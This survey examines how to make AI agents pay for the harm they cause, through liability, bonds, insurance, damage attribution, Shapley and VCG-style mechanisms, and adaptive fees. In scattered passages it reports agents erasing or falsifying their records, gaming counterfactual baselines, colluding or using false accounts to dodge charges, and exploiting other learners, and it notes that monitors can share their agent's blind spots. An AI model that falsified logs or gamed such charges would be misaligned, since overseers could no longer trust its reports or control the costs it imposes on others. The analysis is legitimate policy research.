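The law may resist holding principals liable for harm their agents cause. Few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal is usually liable only for what its agent had real or apparent authority to do. It's hard to say what lies outside the authority of an agent whose only instruction is to make $1 million.

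Hadfield and Koh's other option is to let people sue the agent itself, as they can sue a company. This requires the agent to have assets in its own name that a court can seize. Without a rule about how much the agent must hold, this option recreates Shavell's problem.

Several agents may also cause a harm together. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes, including a faulty model, bad input, a malicious user, an attack by another agent and unplanned interactions. They suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable body, much like a corporation, so that victims would not have to prove which agent was at fault. But if the members split all damages equally, each would pay for only a fraction of the harm caused by its own carelessness.

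A bond ensures that money is available to pay for damage. The operator deposits $100,000 before it starts the agent and loses some or all of the deposit if the agent does damage. The operator in the testing example would then have the full $100,000 at stake. Testing would save it $8,000, so it would test. Requiring a separate bond for each copy also removes the advantage of spreading agents across empty companies.

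Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, want commercial agents above a certain level of autonomy to carry financial guarantees in proportion to their scale and the harm they could do. They note that programmable payment systems would let agents post collateral and use escrow, in which a third party holds the money. Bornstein and Bedi mention a similar deposit that AI companies would get back with interest if their model caused no safety problems within a set period.

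But bonds can shut out operators that should be allowed to take part. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. A law requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who have less but would gladly pay the $100,000. The same would happen to small developers if every agent needed a bond large enough to cover the worst conceivable accident.

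### Insurance and its limits

Insurance lets an operator pay for expected harm without holding enough money for the worst case. But a poor operator has little reason to buy it voluntarily. If an operator has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium covers losses they would never have had to pay. The law can make insurance compulsory, as most US states do for car owners.

A fair premium for the agent in the example is $10,000 without the extra testing and $2,000 with it. If the insurer can check whether the operator has tested, the operator saves $8,000 on the premium by testing. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and full cover removes any financial reason to test. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) shows that when insurers can't observe care, compulsory insurance can make people less careful than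 they would be with their own assets at risk.

Catalini and colleagues think that insurers of agents will need detailed, up-to-date information about how each system behaves, including near misses. They want regulators to require standard incident reports and records of each agent's steps, because insurers have no basis for setting prices without them.

The largest risks may be uninsurable even with good records. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing $100,000 of harm in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer will usually pay between $8 million and $12 million a year. If the agents are copies with the same hidden fault, it may pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is $10 million a year either way, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year. Catalini and colleagues warn that private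 insurers may be unable to cover the wider side effects of systems close to human-level general intelligence.

A government can also set safety standards. Shavell points out that this helps even when whoever causes the harm has no money, but only if the regulator knows which precautions to require. Operators that meet the standard don't pay for the remaining harm, so they may run too many agents. He also considers criminal penalties, which could deter an operator with little to lose financially but are expensive to impose.

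### Records that a court can use

Darapaneni and colleagues want to base liability on a record that links an agent's source data to its decision, its action and the effect, with an entry every time one agent hands work to another. The record could show, for instance, which catalogue page misled a purchasing agent.

Tomašev and colleagues would add several layers of oversight to their tamper-proof records. Automated monitors would flag suspicious activity, other automated systems could freeze the transaction and collect evidence, and people would review the hardest cases. They claim only that this makes the question of who is liable manageable, not that it settles it. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI monitor with the same blind spots as the agent it checks may miss exactly the failures that matter most.

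Hadfield and Koh note that agents might erase or falsify their records if nothing prevents it. They also ask how long a bad record should follow an agent, since one accidental breach of contract may not justify a permanent ban.

### Harms too small to sue over

Even with good records and ample insurance, liability misses small losses spread across many people, which are the kind of harm that fees handle best. If an agent makes 100,000 people wait, at a cost of 2 cents each, it does $2,000 of damage. Nobody will sue over 2 cents, and most victims will never know an agent delayed them.

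Operators then have little reason to check their agents' work. Suppose 2 per cent of an agent's tasks go wrong and each failure costs strangers $50 in total. The expected harm is $1 per task, so a check that costs 60 cents and catches every failure is worth making. If strangers recover only a quarter of their losses, the operator expects to pay 25 cents per task and skips the check. More generally, firms' spending on verification collapses in Catalini and colleagues' model when harms are diffuse or enforcement is weak.

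A platform could charge the operator $2,000 for the delay its agent caused without identifying any victims or proving anything in court. But it would need a reasonable estimate of that delay.

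## Can the damage be measured?

A platform that charges for delay can get by with a fairly rough estimate of the damage. In the two-agent queue, the right fee is 3 per request, and other fees give these results:

| Fee per request | Requests each | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 |
| 2 | 3⅓ | 35.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 36 |
| 4 | 2⅔ | 35.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 |
| 9 | 1 | 20 |

At a fee of *t*, the agents lose 4(*t* − 3)²/9 of the best possible welfare. Small errors reduce welfare only slightly because the loss grows with the square of the error. A fee of 6, twice the right one, does no better than charging nothing, and a fee of 9 does much worse. In the five-agent queue, too, any fee between zero and twice the right one is better than no fee. A platform that might be wrong by a large factor should therefore guess low, because only a fee that is too high can do worse than no fee.

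An estimate that is right on average may still be useless. A fee that swings between 0 and 6 from day to day averages 3, but welfare is 32 every day.

The platform may also blame the wrong agent. Suppose it charges A 6 per request and B nothing. A then stops sending, B sends 6 requests, and welfare is 36 because both agents' requests are equally valuable. B's operator gets all of it, but someone who looked only at the total would think the fee was working perfectly.

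### Damage compared with what?

Any measure of damage depends on the counterfactual baseline, in which the agent could be absent, present but idle, or behaving as it normally does. Suppose A and B each send 4 requests, A normally sends 3, and A's open connection takes an extra 1 off each of B's answers even when A sends nothing.

| Baseline | A's bill | Price of one more request |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 20 | 4 |
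| A idle | 16 | 4 |
| A sends its usual 3 | 4 | 4 |

All three baselines put the same price on A's next request, so they give A the same reason to hold back. But only the absent baseline charges for the open connection, so under the other two A's operator has no reason to disconnect A at night.

The "usual" baseline is also easy to manipulate. If A sends 10 requests a minute for long enough to make that its usual rate, it can then go back to 4 and be paid 24 for cutting back. A negligence rule avoids this by comparing the agent with a careful agent instead of with its own past behavior.

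Removing an agent sometimes leaves no outcome to measure. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, study pairs of language models in which a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. They can remove the Thinker and let the Solver work alone, but removing the Solver leaves no answer to score. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, suggest replacing an absent agent with one that does nothing or with a fixed reference model, but they offer no experiments.

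*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) compares two baselines for measuring an agent's contribution, one that deletes the agent and one that averages over what it usually does, as COMA did. Averaging works even in a chain of agents that would break if one were removed. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that either baseline can train an agent towards what is best for the team, provided the baseline doesn't depend on what the agent just did. An agent that can shift its own baseline breaks this condition, as A did by inflating its usual traffic.

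### One crash, two agents

Suppose a rule charges each agent for the difference it made. A and B each run a heavy job, the server crashes, and the crash costs other people 10. If either job alone would have crashed the server, removing just one changes nothing, so both agents pay 0. If the crash took both jobs, removing either one would have prevented it, so each agent pays 10.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always divides the damage exactly. It imagines the agents arriving one at a time, charges each for the damage its arrival adds, and averages over every possible order. If *D*(*S*) is the damage that a group *S* would do, agent *i*'s share among *n* agents is

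*φ_i* = Σ |*S*|!(*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*! × [*D*(*S* with *i*) − *D*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all groups that don't include *i*. When either job alone is enough, whoever arrives first adds 10 and the other adds nothing. When it takes both, the second to arrive adds all 10. Each agent is first in half of the orders, so its share is 5 in both cases.

| Rule | Either job is enough | Both jobs are needed |
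|---|---|---|
| Remove one agent | 0 each, 0 in total | 10 each, 20 in total |
| Shapley value | 5 each, 10 in total | 5 each, 10 in total |

Shapley charges add up to the right total, but they can give the wrong incentive. Suppose a crash happens only if both jobs run, and each job is worth 7 to its operator. Welfare is highest, at 7, when only one job runs. If B is already running its job, A would pay 10 under the removal rule, so A stays out. Under the Shapley value A would pay only 5, so both run their jobs and welfare is 14 − 10 = 4.

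The removal rule has a weakness when either job alone is enough to cause the crash. Suppose each job is worth only 4. If both run, welfare is 8 − 10 = −2, so neither should. But each agent pays nothing and keeps 4, because neither could prevent the crash by stopping alone. Each has the right incentive given what the other is doing, yet both keep running. Under the Shapley value, each would pay 5 for a job worth 4, so each has a reason to stop. Once one stops, the other faces the full 10 and stops too.

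The difference is even clearer in the shared queue. When both agents send 4 requests, each of the 8 answers loses 8 to delay, for a total loss of 64. The Shapley value assigns 32 of this to each agent. But each agent already loses 32 on its own answers, so a Shapley charge would add nothing and both would keep sending 4. Removing A would cut the total loss by 48, from 64 to 16. A already bears 32 of that 48, and the other 16 is the loss its requests impose on B.

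A platform that wants to change behaviour should therefore charge each agent for the difference it makes to the total damage. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a repair bill that somebody has to pay in full. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that one rule generally can't both motivate a team's members and exactly divide what the team produces, because exact division gives them too little reason to make an effort.

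### Finding the culprit in a team of language models

Much of the recent work on measuring agents' effects is about teams of language models. Developers of these teams want to know which agent to train or repair when the team gets only one score.

Results alone aren't enough to measure the damage. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that two systems can have identical agents and identical patterns of results even though one agent affects the results in one system and not in the other. For example, suppose A and B each run a heavy job on half of all days, at random. In one system the server crashes whenever A runs its job, and in the other whenever B does. Both servers crash on half of all days, so a list of crashes can't distinguish them. A list that also records who ran a job each day would soon distinguish them. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that such records are enough, given unlimited data.

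They also prove that once agents interact, no fixed number per agent can account for the results of every possible group. In the crash that needed both jobs, for example, each agent alone does no damage, but together they do 10.

Reading the records is hard, too. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that examines the full log of a failed run, works out which earlier messages each step relied on, and checks whether the agent used them properly. In one run, a program correctly found the two presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart, but the next agent misread one of the towns, and later agents passed on the error.

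Across five test sets, the method identified the right agent 66.8 per cent of the time on average and the right step 57.6 per cent of the time, the highest averages of the eight methods compared. Checking all 1,228 failed runs cost only about $1.90.

If a platform billed operators at this level of accuracy, an operator whose agent did 100 of damage would expect to pay about 67, and innocent operators would pay the other 33. Raising every bill by half would restore the guilty operator's incentive, but innocent operators would then pay about 50.

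Real failures are probably harder to trace than that average suggests. On two test sets that use the same type of agent team, Magentic-One, Guo and colleagues' method found the right agent in 84 per cent of runs with a planted error, but in only 58.6 per cent of runs that had failed naturally. The planted errors come from a collection of 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the collection's makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. Removing the error would always have saved the run, so the collection leaves out failures that either of two agents would have caused alone. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that blame in such teams is often ambiguous, and introduces an expert-labelled test set that allows for several points of view.

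Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* to relying on logs at all, because a reader can't separate what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They propose restarting the agent from a saved state, changing only the suspected part of its history, and observing the result.

Reruns from a saved state can differ from the original run without anyone noticing. In one experiment, researchers saved 24 states of a test environment and had a fixed script continue from each. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved copies had left out the position in the random-number sequence that decided when tools would fail. Saving that position too removed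 every difference. The final score was the same throughout, so the error may not have mattered here, but a platform that compared its reruns only with each other would have missed it.

### What it costs to remove an agent

Li and colleagues used removal to train their pairs. The Thinker's reward was the pair's score minus the Solver's score alone, so a Thinker whose reasoning made no difference got no reward. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the four models in their main comparison scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher with this reward than with a shared one, but a fifth model, trained with a different algorithm, scored 2.6 points lower. Results on other tests were also mixed. On one set of competition problems, the change ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. These are single training runs, so the small gains could be luck. The method also requires scoring extra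 answers.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner that assigns tasks to workers that search the web or run code. The method scores each worker by blanking out its contribution and comparing the team's results with and without it. The paper calls this Shapley credit, but the method removes only one worker at a time, so it would miss a crash that two workers had each done enough to cause alone. The average score on four sets of questions was 32.56, against 30.81 for the best rival method. Training took about twice as long (1,345 seconds per batch instead of 684), but the trained team then used roughly 9 per cent fewer tokens per question.

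By this measure, about 13 per cent of the workers that the planner called on after training helped, and 4.4 per cent did harm. Removing any one of the other 83 per cent made no difference. Many of them were probably useless, but some may have duplicated another worker and would have mattered if that worker had been missing.

A true Shapley value requires a result for every possible group. Three agents form 7 groups, ten form 1,023 and twenty form more than a million. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to avoid the reruns. Their method reads a single log, traces each part of the final answer back to the agents that supplied it, and calculates Shapley shares from those links. They compared it with the true values on 50 medical questions, using three agents:

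| Method | Model calls per question | Agreement with true ranking (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| True Shapley value | 95.9 | 1 |
| Remove one agent at a time | 54.8 | 0.575 |
| Ask a model to judge the whole log | 13.7 | 0.479 |
| Trace the answer's parts | 13.7 | 0.814 |

This is a large saving, but the test was easy because the three agents worked on separate parts of each question and never influenced one another. In more complicated teams, Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little to the answer but could ruin it when the researchers corrupted their messages. A regulator may therefore learn little about how much damage an agent could do by measuring what it contributes.

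A measure that is easy to compute can also measure the wrong thing. Ben-Gal and Tong consider a router that receives answers from two agents and picks the first agent's 80 per cent of the time. If both answers are right, removing the first agent loses nothing. A rule that rewards whichever agent the router picks still pays the first agent 0.8 on average, all of which would otherwise have gone to the other agent. If the first agent is wrong and the other is right, the first agent's true contribution is −0.8, but the rule pays it 0 instead of charging it.

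They then trained teams of nine agents on school mathematics problems. Agents that learned from an estimate of their own contribution beat copies that learned from a shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three agents there was no clear difference, presumably because there was less noise from teammates to remove. The estimates can also be very noisy. In smaller teams with a trained router, one estimate was 15 times as noisy as a shared reward, because the router rarely picked some of the agents, which left little data on them. A platform would have the same trouble with an agent that rarely acts but occasionally causes serious harm.

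Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for a compromise between judging one agent and judging every group. If three robots carry a fridge together, the useful thing to measure is what all three achieved. The method combines baselines for one agent, all agents, and a set of agents whose actions seem closely linked. It performed well in simulated StarCraft battles.

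In all these experiments, the agents share a goal, and researchers can read their logs, switch them off and run them again. Rival operators have no reason to give each other that kind of access. A platform can see the requests that a rival's agent sends but not why it sends them, and it can't ask the operator to rerun the same day with the agent switched off.

A platform can measure congestion by running a small experiment. If it briefly holds back one agent's requests at random times, it can see how much faster everyone else's answers arrive. This shows how many seconds of delay the agent causes, but not how much that time is worth to the other operators.

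### Asking the victims

A platform can ask operators what a delay costs them, but they will exaggerate if a bigger claim brings a bigger payment. A payment rule that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973 removes this incentive. Everyone reports what each outcome is worth to them, the platform picks the outcome with the highest total value, and each party pays an amount equal to the loss that its presence causes the others.

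Suppose A would gain 7 by running a heavy job at noon instead of midnight, and that this would harm B by 4 and C by 2. If everyone is honest, the platform allows the job because the gain of 7 is more than the total harm of 6. A pays 6, which leaves it 1 better off.

Now suppose B claims that the job would cost it 6. The claims add up to 8, so the platform refuses the job. Without B, the job would have gone ahead, and A and C would have been 5 better off between them. B therefore pays 5 to avoid a loss of 4, so it would have done better to tell the truth. This holds in general because each party ends up with the total welfare minus an amount it can't influence, so it benefits most when the platform picks the truly best outcome.

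For the five operators whose requests were worth 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6 before delay, this rule admits the four with the most valuable requests and charges each of them 3. This equals the Pigouvian fee, but the platform found it without knowing anything about the requests in advance.

Paying victims whatever they claim gives them a reason to exaggerate. B loses 4 and C loses 2 when the job runs, so giving them the 6 that A pays seems fair, but B could claim 4.9 and the job would still go ahead because the claims would total less than A's gain of 7. The platform can keep both honest by paying each victim A's gain minus the other victim's loss, which is 5 for B and 3 for C. Those payments total 8, so someone else must provide the 2 that A's payment doesn't cover. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no rule can make honesty everyone's best choice whatever the others report,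 always pick the best outcome, and also balance its budget.

Collusion is a more serious problem for software agents. Suppose the platform pays no compensation, and B and C agree to claim losses of 10 each. The platform refuses A's job. Removing B's claim wouldn't change that, because C's 10 still exceeds A's 7, so B pays nothing, and neither does C by the same reasoning. They have blocked a job worth 7 to avoid losses of 6, and they needed only one message to each other to arrange it.

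### When the parties know more than the regulator

Hal Varian's 1994 paper, *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, proposes a different solution for cases where the agents know how much damage is being done but the regulator doesn't. Each side names a price that directly affects the other side's payments but not its own.

Suppose A earns 12*x* − *x*² by sending *x* requests to a server that also runs B's website, and each request costs B 4. Left alone, A sends 6 requests and earns 36 while B loses 24, for a welfare of 12. The best number is 4 requests, which gives a welfare of 16. Varian's mechanism has two stages:

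1. B names the price that A must pay per request, and A names the price that B will receive per request. A also pays a fine that grows with the gap between the two prices.
2. A decides how many requests to send.

To avoid the fine, A names the price it expects B to name. B can't raise the payment it receives per request, but it can influence how many requests A sends. If A names 5, B makes a profit of 1 on every request and wants more of them, so it lowers the price A pays. If A names 3, B loses 1 on every request, so it raises the price to discourage them. A price of 4 is the only one that neither side has a reason to change. A then sends 4 requests and pays 16, which exactly covers B's loss.

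The regulator only has to count requests and pass on the money, and the budget balances once the prices match. But A has to know how much its requests harm B, or at least predict B's price. Two agents that deal with each other every minute could learn this by adjusting their prices in small steps, but an agent that meets a thousand strangers a day probably couldn't.

In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents work out payments more informally. Before acting, each agent judges whether its plan will help or harm the others, and offers or requests money accordingly. Afterwards, the agents estimate their Shapley values and negotiate a final settlement. In one example, an agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that another can escape and earn 10. Together they gain 9, or 4.5 each, so the agent that escapes owes the lever-puller 5.5.

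This requires the agents to be honest about their costs. If the lever-puller says that pulling the lever cost 3, the apparent gain falls to 7, its share becomes 3.5, and it receives 6.5. Li and colleagues limit a similar risk in a method that lets two teammates rate themselves and each other. An outside check of the answer sets most of the reward, and the ratings can shift it only slightly. A platform could similarly accept only claims close to its own estimate of the damage.

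### False identities and inflated claims

An operator that can open a second account doesn't need a partner to collude. In the example with the noon job, B could claim 10 from each of two accounts and block A without paying anything.

An operator can also evade the removal rule by using false identities. If A's heavy job crashes the server by itself, A pays 10. But if A's operator sends the same job from two accounts, removing either one wouldn't have prevented the crash, so both accounts pay 0. Under the Shapley value, each account pays 5, so the operator still pays 10. But when agents share a gain, the Shapley value can reward an operator for using extra accounts. If a task worth 10 needs both A and B, each gets 5. If A's operator splits its part between two accounts and the task needs both of them, each of the three accounts gets 3⅓, and A's operator collects 6⅔.

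The platform can stop all of these tricks if it can tell which accounts belong to the same operator and treats them as one agent. That makes the verified ownership records Tomašev and colleagues propose more important than the choice between the formulas. The records don't help when separate operators collude.

An operator with a single, legitimate account can still lie about its losses. The platform's logs can show that an operator waited two seconds, but not that the wait cost it $5. The platform can partly check such claims by offering every operator a faster queue at a price. An operator that claims to lose $5 from each delay but won't pay $1 to avoid it is probably exaggerating.

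## Do agents change their behaviour when paid or charged?

Agents that learn from their payoffs respond to fees, in theory and in simulations, because their learning rule does nothing except raise those payoffs. Language models are harder to predict because a fee is just one line of text among many in their input.

### Moving the fee while the agents learn

Repeatedly charging the last measured damage finds the right fee in the five-agent queue, but it works poorly with many agents. If a thousand agents share the queue and pay nothing, one more request does nearly 12 of damage, so the platform charges nearly 12 and the queue almost empties. The platform then measures almost no damage and drops the fee to almost zero, and the agents all come back. These swings take about 350 rounds to shrink by half.

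A platform that moves the fee only halfway towards the measured damage does much better. Its first step raises the fee from 0 to 5.988, just below the right fee of 5.994.

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) proposed a general rule of this kind in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, and developed it further in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2025):

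*new fee* = (1 − *β*) × *old fee* + *β* × *current marginal damage*,

where *β* is between 0 and 1. The agents adjust at the same time, each by its own method. Over time *β* has to shrink faster than the agents' own steps do, so that the fee looks almost fixed to them while they learn. For example, if the agents move a fraction *k*^(−0.6) of the way to their best choice in round *k*, *β* could be *k*^(−0.9). In round 1,000, the agents would then move 1.6 per cent of the way and the fee 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

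The fee stops changing only when it equals the marginal damage, and agents stop adjusting how many requests they send only when one more would earn them exactly the fee. Once both have settled, the sender's gain from one more request equals the harm to everyone else, so no change in the number of requests would raise welfare.

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the fee reaches this point under two main conditions. The agents must settle at a Nash equilibrium under any fixed fee, and the fee must be one that would reach its resting point if the agents adjusted instantly. A common fee in the five-agent queue meets the second condition from any start, because the measured damage is above the fee when the fee is below 4.8 and below the fee when the fee is above 4.8. On a road network, the proof covers only tolls that start close to the right ones.

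The rule can also give each agent its own fee, but then the proof that there is only one resting point does not apply to the queue. The proof assumes a single best joint outcome, whereas in the queue, as with difference rewards, every way of splitting 6 requests between A and B is equally good. If the platform starts by charging A 4 more than B and the agents adjust quickly, the gap never closes, and A ends up sending one request while B sends five.

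A planner could instead change the fee slightly, see whether welfare rises, and keep going in whichever direction helps, but this method can get stuck. Maheshwari and colleagues give the example of two identical roads, where the delay on each equals its share of the traffic. Total delay is lowest, at ½, when traffic splits evenly. If the tolls are 3 and 0, everyone takes the free road and total delay is 1. Lowering the toll from 3 to 2.9 changes nobody's route, so this planner sees no reason to change the tolls. The damage rule lowers the toll on the empty road towards 0 and raises the toll on the full road towards 1, until some drivers switch.

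The planner needs to know only the current damage, not how the agents learn. But the theorem assumes that they do learn, so a platform can't use it to determine whether a particular agent will respond.

### Payments that fade away

Agents sometimes get stuck in one equilibrium when a better one is available. Suppose two agents exchange data in an old format and could switch to a new one. They earn 0.5 each if both keep the old format and 0.6 each if both switch. If only one switches, it earns 0 and the other still earns 0.5, so neither has an incentive to switch first.

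*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) shows how a mediator can change agents' behaviour by watching and paying them. The mediator promises 0.1 to any agent that uses the new format, plus 1 more if the other agent hasn't switched. Switching now earns an agent 1.1 instead of 0.5 if the other hasn't switched, and 0.7 instead of 0.5 if it has, so switching is better either way. Once both have switched, the mediator pays each agent only the 0.1.

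The proof assumes only that each agent has "no regret", meaning that in the long run its average payoff is at least as high as if it had stuck to any single choice. Many standard learning algorithms have this property. The longer the mediator plans to run the scheme, the smaller the bonus can be, because the agents have more time to detect it.

With such algorithms, the guaranteed limit on the average payment falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds. For two agents whose total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the limit after 100 million rounds is about 0.06, on a scale where the largest payoff is 1. Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten these figures. The total payment must still grow without limit, because agents can use up a fixed budget and then return to their old behaviour without breaking the no-regret assumption.

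The most important condition is that the outcome the payments aim for must already be an equilibrium without them. In the shared queue, sending 3 requests each is not an equilibrium, because if A and B can send only 3 or 4, each gains 2 by sending 4 when the other sends 3. A mediator would have to pay each of them 2 every round forever, and that total of 4 per round is all that restraint adds to welfare. A fee of 3 per request produces the same restraint and brings in money. So fading payments can help agents agree on a standard, but they can't replace a congestion charge.

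The result is also weaker when a game has several steps and the mediator sees only the moves the agents actually make. No fixed cap on a single payment is then high enough for every game. The cap has to grow with the length of the scheme, and the guarantee improves only with the eighth root of the number of rounds.

### Agents that learn whom to reward

In both schemes, someone outside the game decides what to pay for. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) built agents that learn for themselves what to pay for.

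One of their tests is a game called Escape Room. The two-agent version has the same payoffs as the *Shapley-Coop* example, in which one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. An agent that goes to the door when nobody is at the lever also loses 1. Selfish learners either stay where they are or wait at the door.

Letting agents hand each other rewards doesn't solve this by itself. If A gives B a reward for pulling the lever, B needs many rounds of training before it pulls the lever more often. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges A's gift by what happens within the same round, so A mostly sees the cost. The method that Yang and colleagues call Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) has A look further ahead:

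1. The agents play a round, and each rewards the others according to its current rule.
2. Each recipient adjusts its behaviour to earn more, counting the gifts as earnings.
3. The agents play again with their adjusted behaviour.
4. Each giver works out how a small change in its gifts would have changed the recipients' adjustments, and how that would have changed its own earnings in the second round. It then moves its rule in the direction that pays, after subtracting the cost of the gifts.

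The last step multiplies the gift's effect on B's behaviour by the effect of B's behaviour on A's reward. Suppose an extra gift of 0.1 makes B 2 percentage points more likely to pull the lever, and an open door is worth 10 to A. The extra gift then brings A 0.2 on average and costs it at most 0.1, so A gives more.

Over 20 training runs, LIO agents came close to the best possible total in Escape Room, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. Selfish learners ended with negative totals. Learners that could give rewards as ordinary actions sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. In Cleanup, where apples grow only while a river is clean, one of two LIO agents became a cleaner, while the other gathered nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. Together they did almost as well as agents under a central controller trained on their joint reward.

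An agent that models how others learn can also exploit them. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for a joint reward near −2. When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent paid the other to cooperate while defecting itself, and the joint reward was near −3. That is better than the −4 from mutual defection, but most of the benefit goes to the agent that pays. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such misuse.

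The method also gives A unusual power over B, because A's gifts go straight into the reward that trains B, and B can't refuse them. It requires A to know or estimate what B observes and how B learns. Rival operators would be unlikely to allow this.

### A planner that learns to tax

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, gave the job of setting payments to a central planner. (LOPT stands for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax.) After each step of a game, the planner looks at the state of the game, what every agent did and what each one earned. It then chooses a tax rate *θ_i* for each agent and a share *δ_i* of the tax revenue, so an agent that earned *r_i* ends up with

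*r_i* − *θ_i r_i* + *δ_i* Σ *θ_j r_j*.

In Escape Room, for instance, the planner can tax the agent at the door at 30 per cent and give all the revenue to the agent at the lever. The door agent then ends up with 7 and the lever agent with 2, which makes pulling the lever worthwhile.

The agents learn from these adjusted rewards, while the planner learns from the sum of the original ones and so keeps the taxes that lead to higher welfare. The planner can save revenue in a "bank" for later steps, and is penalized during training if taxes and allowances don't balance. The two-level design draws on *The AI Economist* (2022), in which a planner learned tax policies for a simulated economy.

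LOPT's charge is formally an income tax. A fixed income tax would not shorten the shared queue, but LOPT's planner can change each agent's rate after every action, so the tax can vary with the harm the agent causes. Like any income tax, it still collects nothing from an agent that earns nothing when it does damage.

In Escape Room, LOPT reached the best totals, and more steadily than LIO. It also came close to the best result in two-agent Cleanup, where LIO failed once the agents could turn around, which the original experiments had not allowed. In a harder version with five agents and a much larger map, Hua and colleagues report that LOPT beat all three methods they compared it with. Two agents became full-time harvesters and paid heavy taxes, one cleaned and lived mostly on allowances, and two did some of each.

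Hua and colleagues also prove that a planner that maximizes welfare will arrive at something equivalent to the optimal Pigouvian tax. But the proof leaves out agents' influence on one another, a major omission in a theory of externalities, so the experiments are better evidence.

Both methods now matter mainly as history. Some later work uses contracts that need every agent's agreement instead of gifts that the recipient can't refuse, and some makes offers by trial and error instead of relying on knowledge of how the other side learns. Deployed agents are also now usually built on language models, which operators don't normally retrain after every bill. Experiments in which a payment is the training signal therefore provide little evidence about how these agents will react to one.

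### Sanctions among language models

The most discouraging result for language models comes from Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family played a public-goods game, a standard test of cooperation. In each of ten rounds, four players get 20 tokens each. Every token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 to each of the four, so it costs the contributor a net 0.6 and gives the other three 1.2 in total. In one version, players can then punish each other anonymously, paying 1 token for each point of punishment, which takes 3 tokens from the target.

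Punishment greatly increases what people contribute. In the models it had the opposite effect:

| Players | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| Qwen 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| Qwen 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| Qwen 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
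| Qwen 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

(The sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training.)

Part of the problem was that the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave more punishment to players that contributed more. The largest model mostly punished those that contributed little. Teo also tried calling the penalty a "fee", a "deduction" or "points", but no label worked consistently better than the others.

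But the experiment has a serious weakness. In the prompts Teo prints, the models are asked how much to contribute without being told that other players can punish them. Human players knew the rules. A penalty can't deter a model that has no information about it, although the model might detect that its earnings had fallen.

The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Even when the prompt announced the final round, in which a purely selfish player would give nothing, the largest model mostly kept contributing. This suggests that it wasn't calculating its payoffs. Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark do defect in the last round.

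*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found models that apparently did work out their payoffs. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a similar game. In each round, every copy chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Each copy earned 52 tokens per round if all contributed fully, and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of choices that gave 5 or less |
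|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, contributed less on average than the ordinary models. But o3-mini's average contribution rose when it reasoned more, and o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting were run only once each. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

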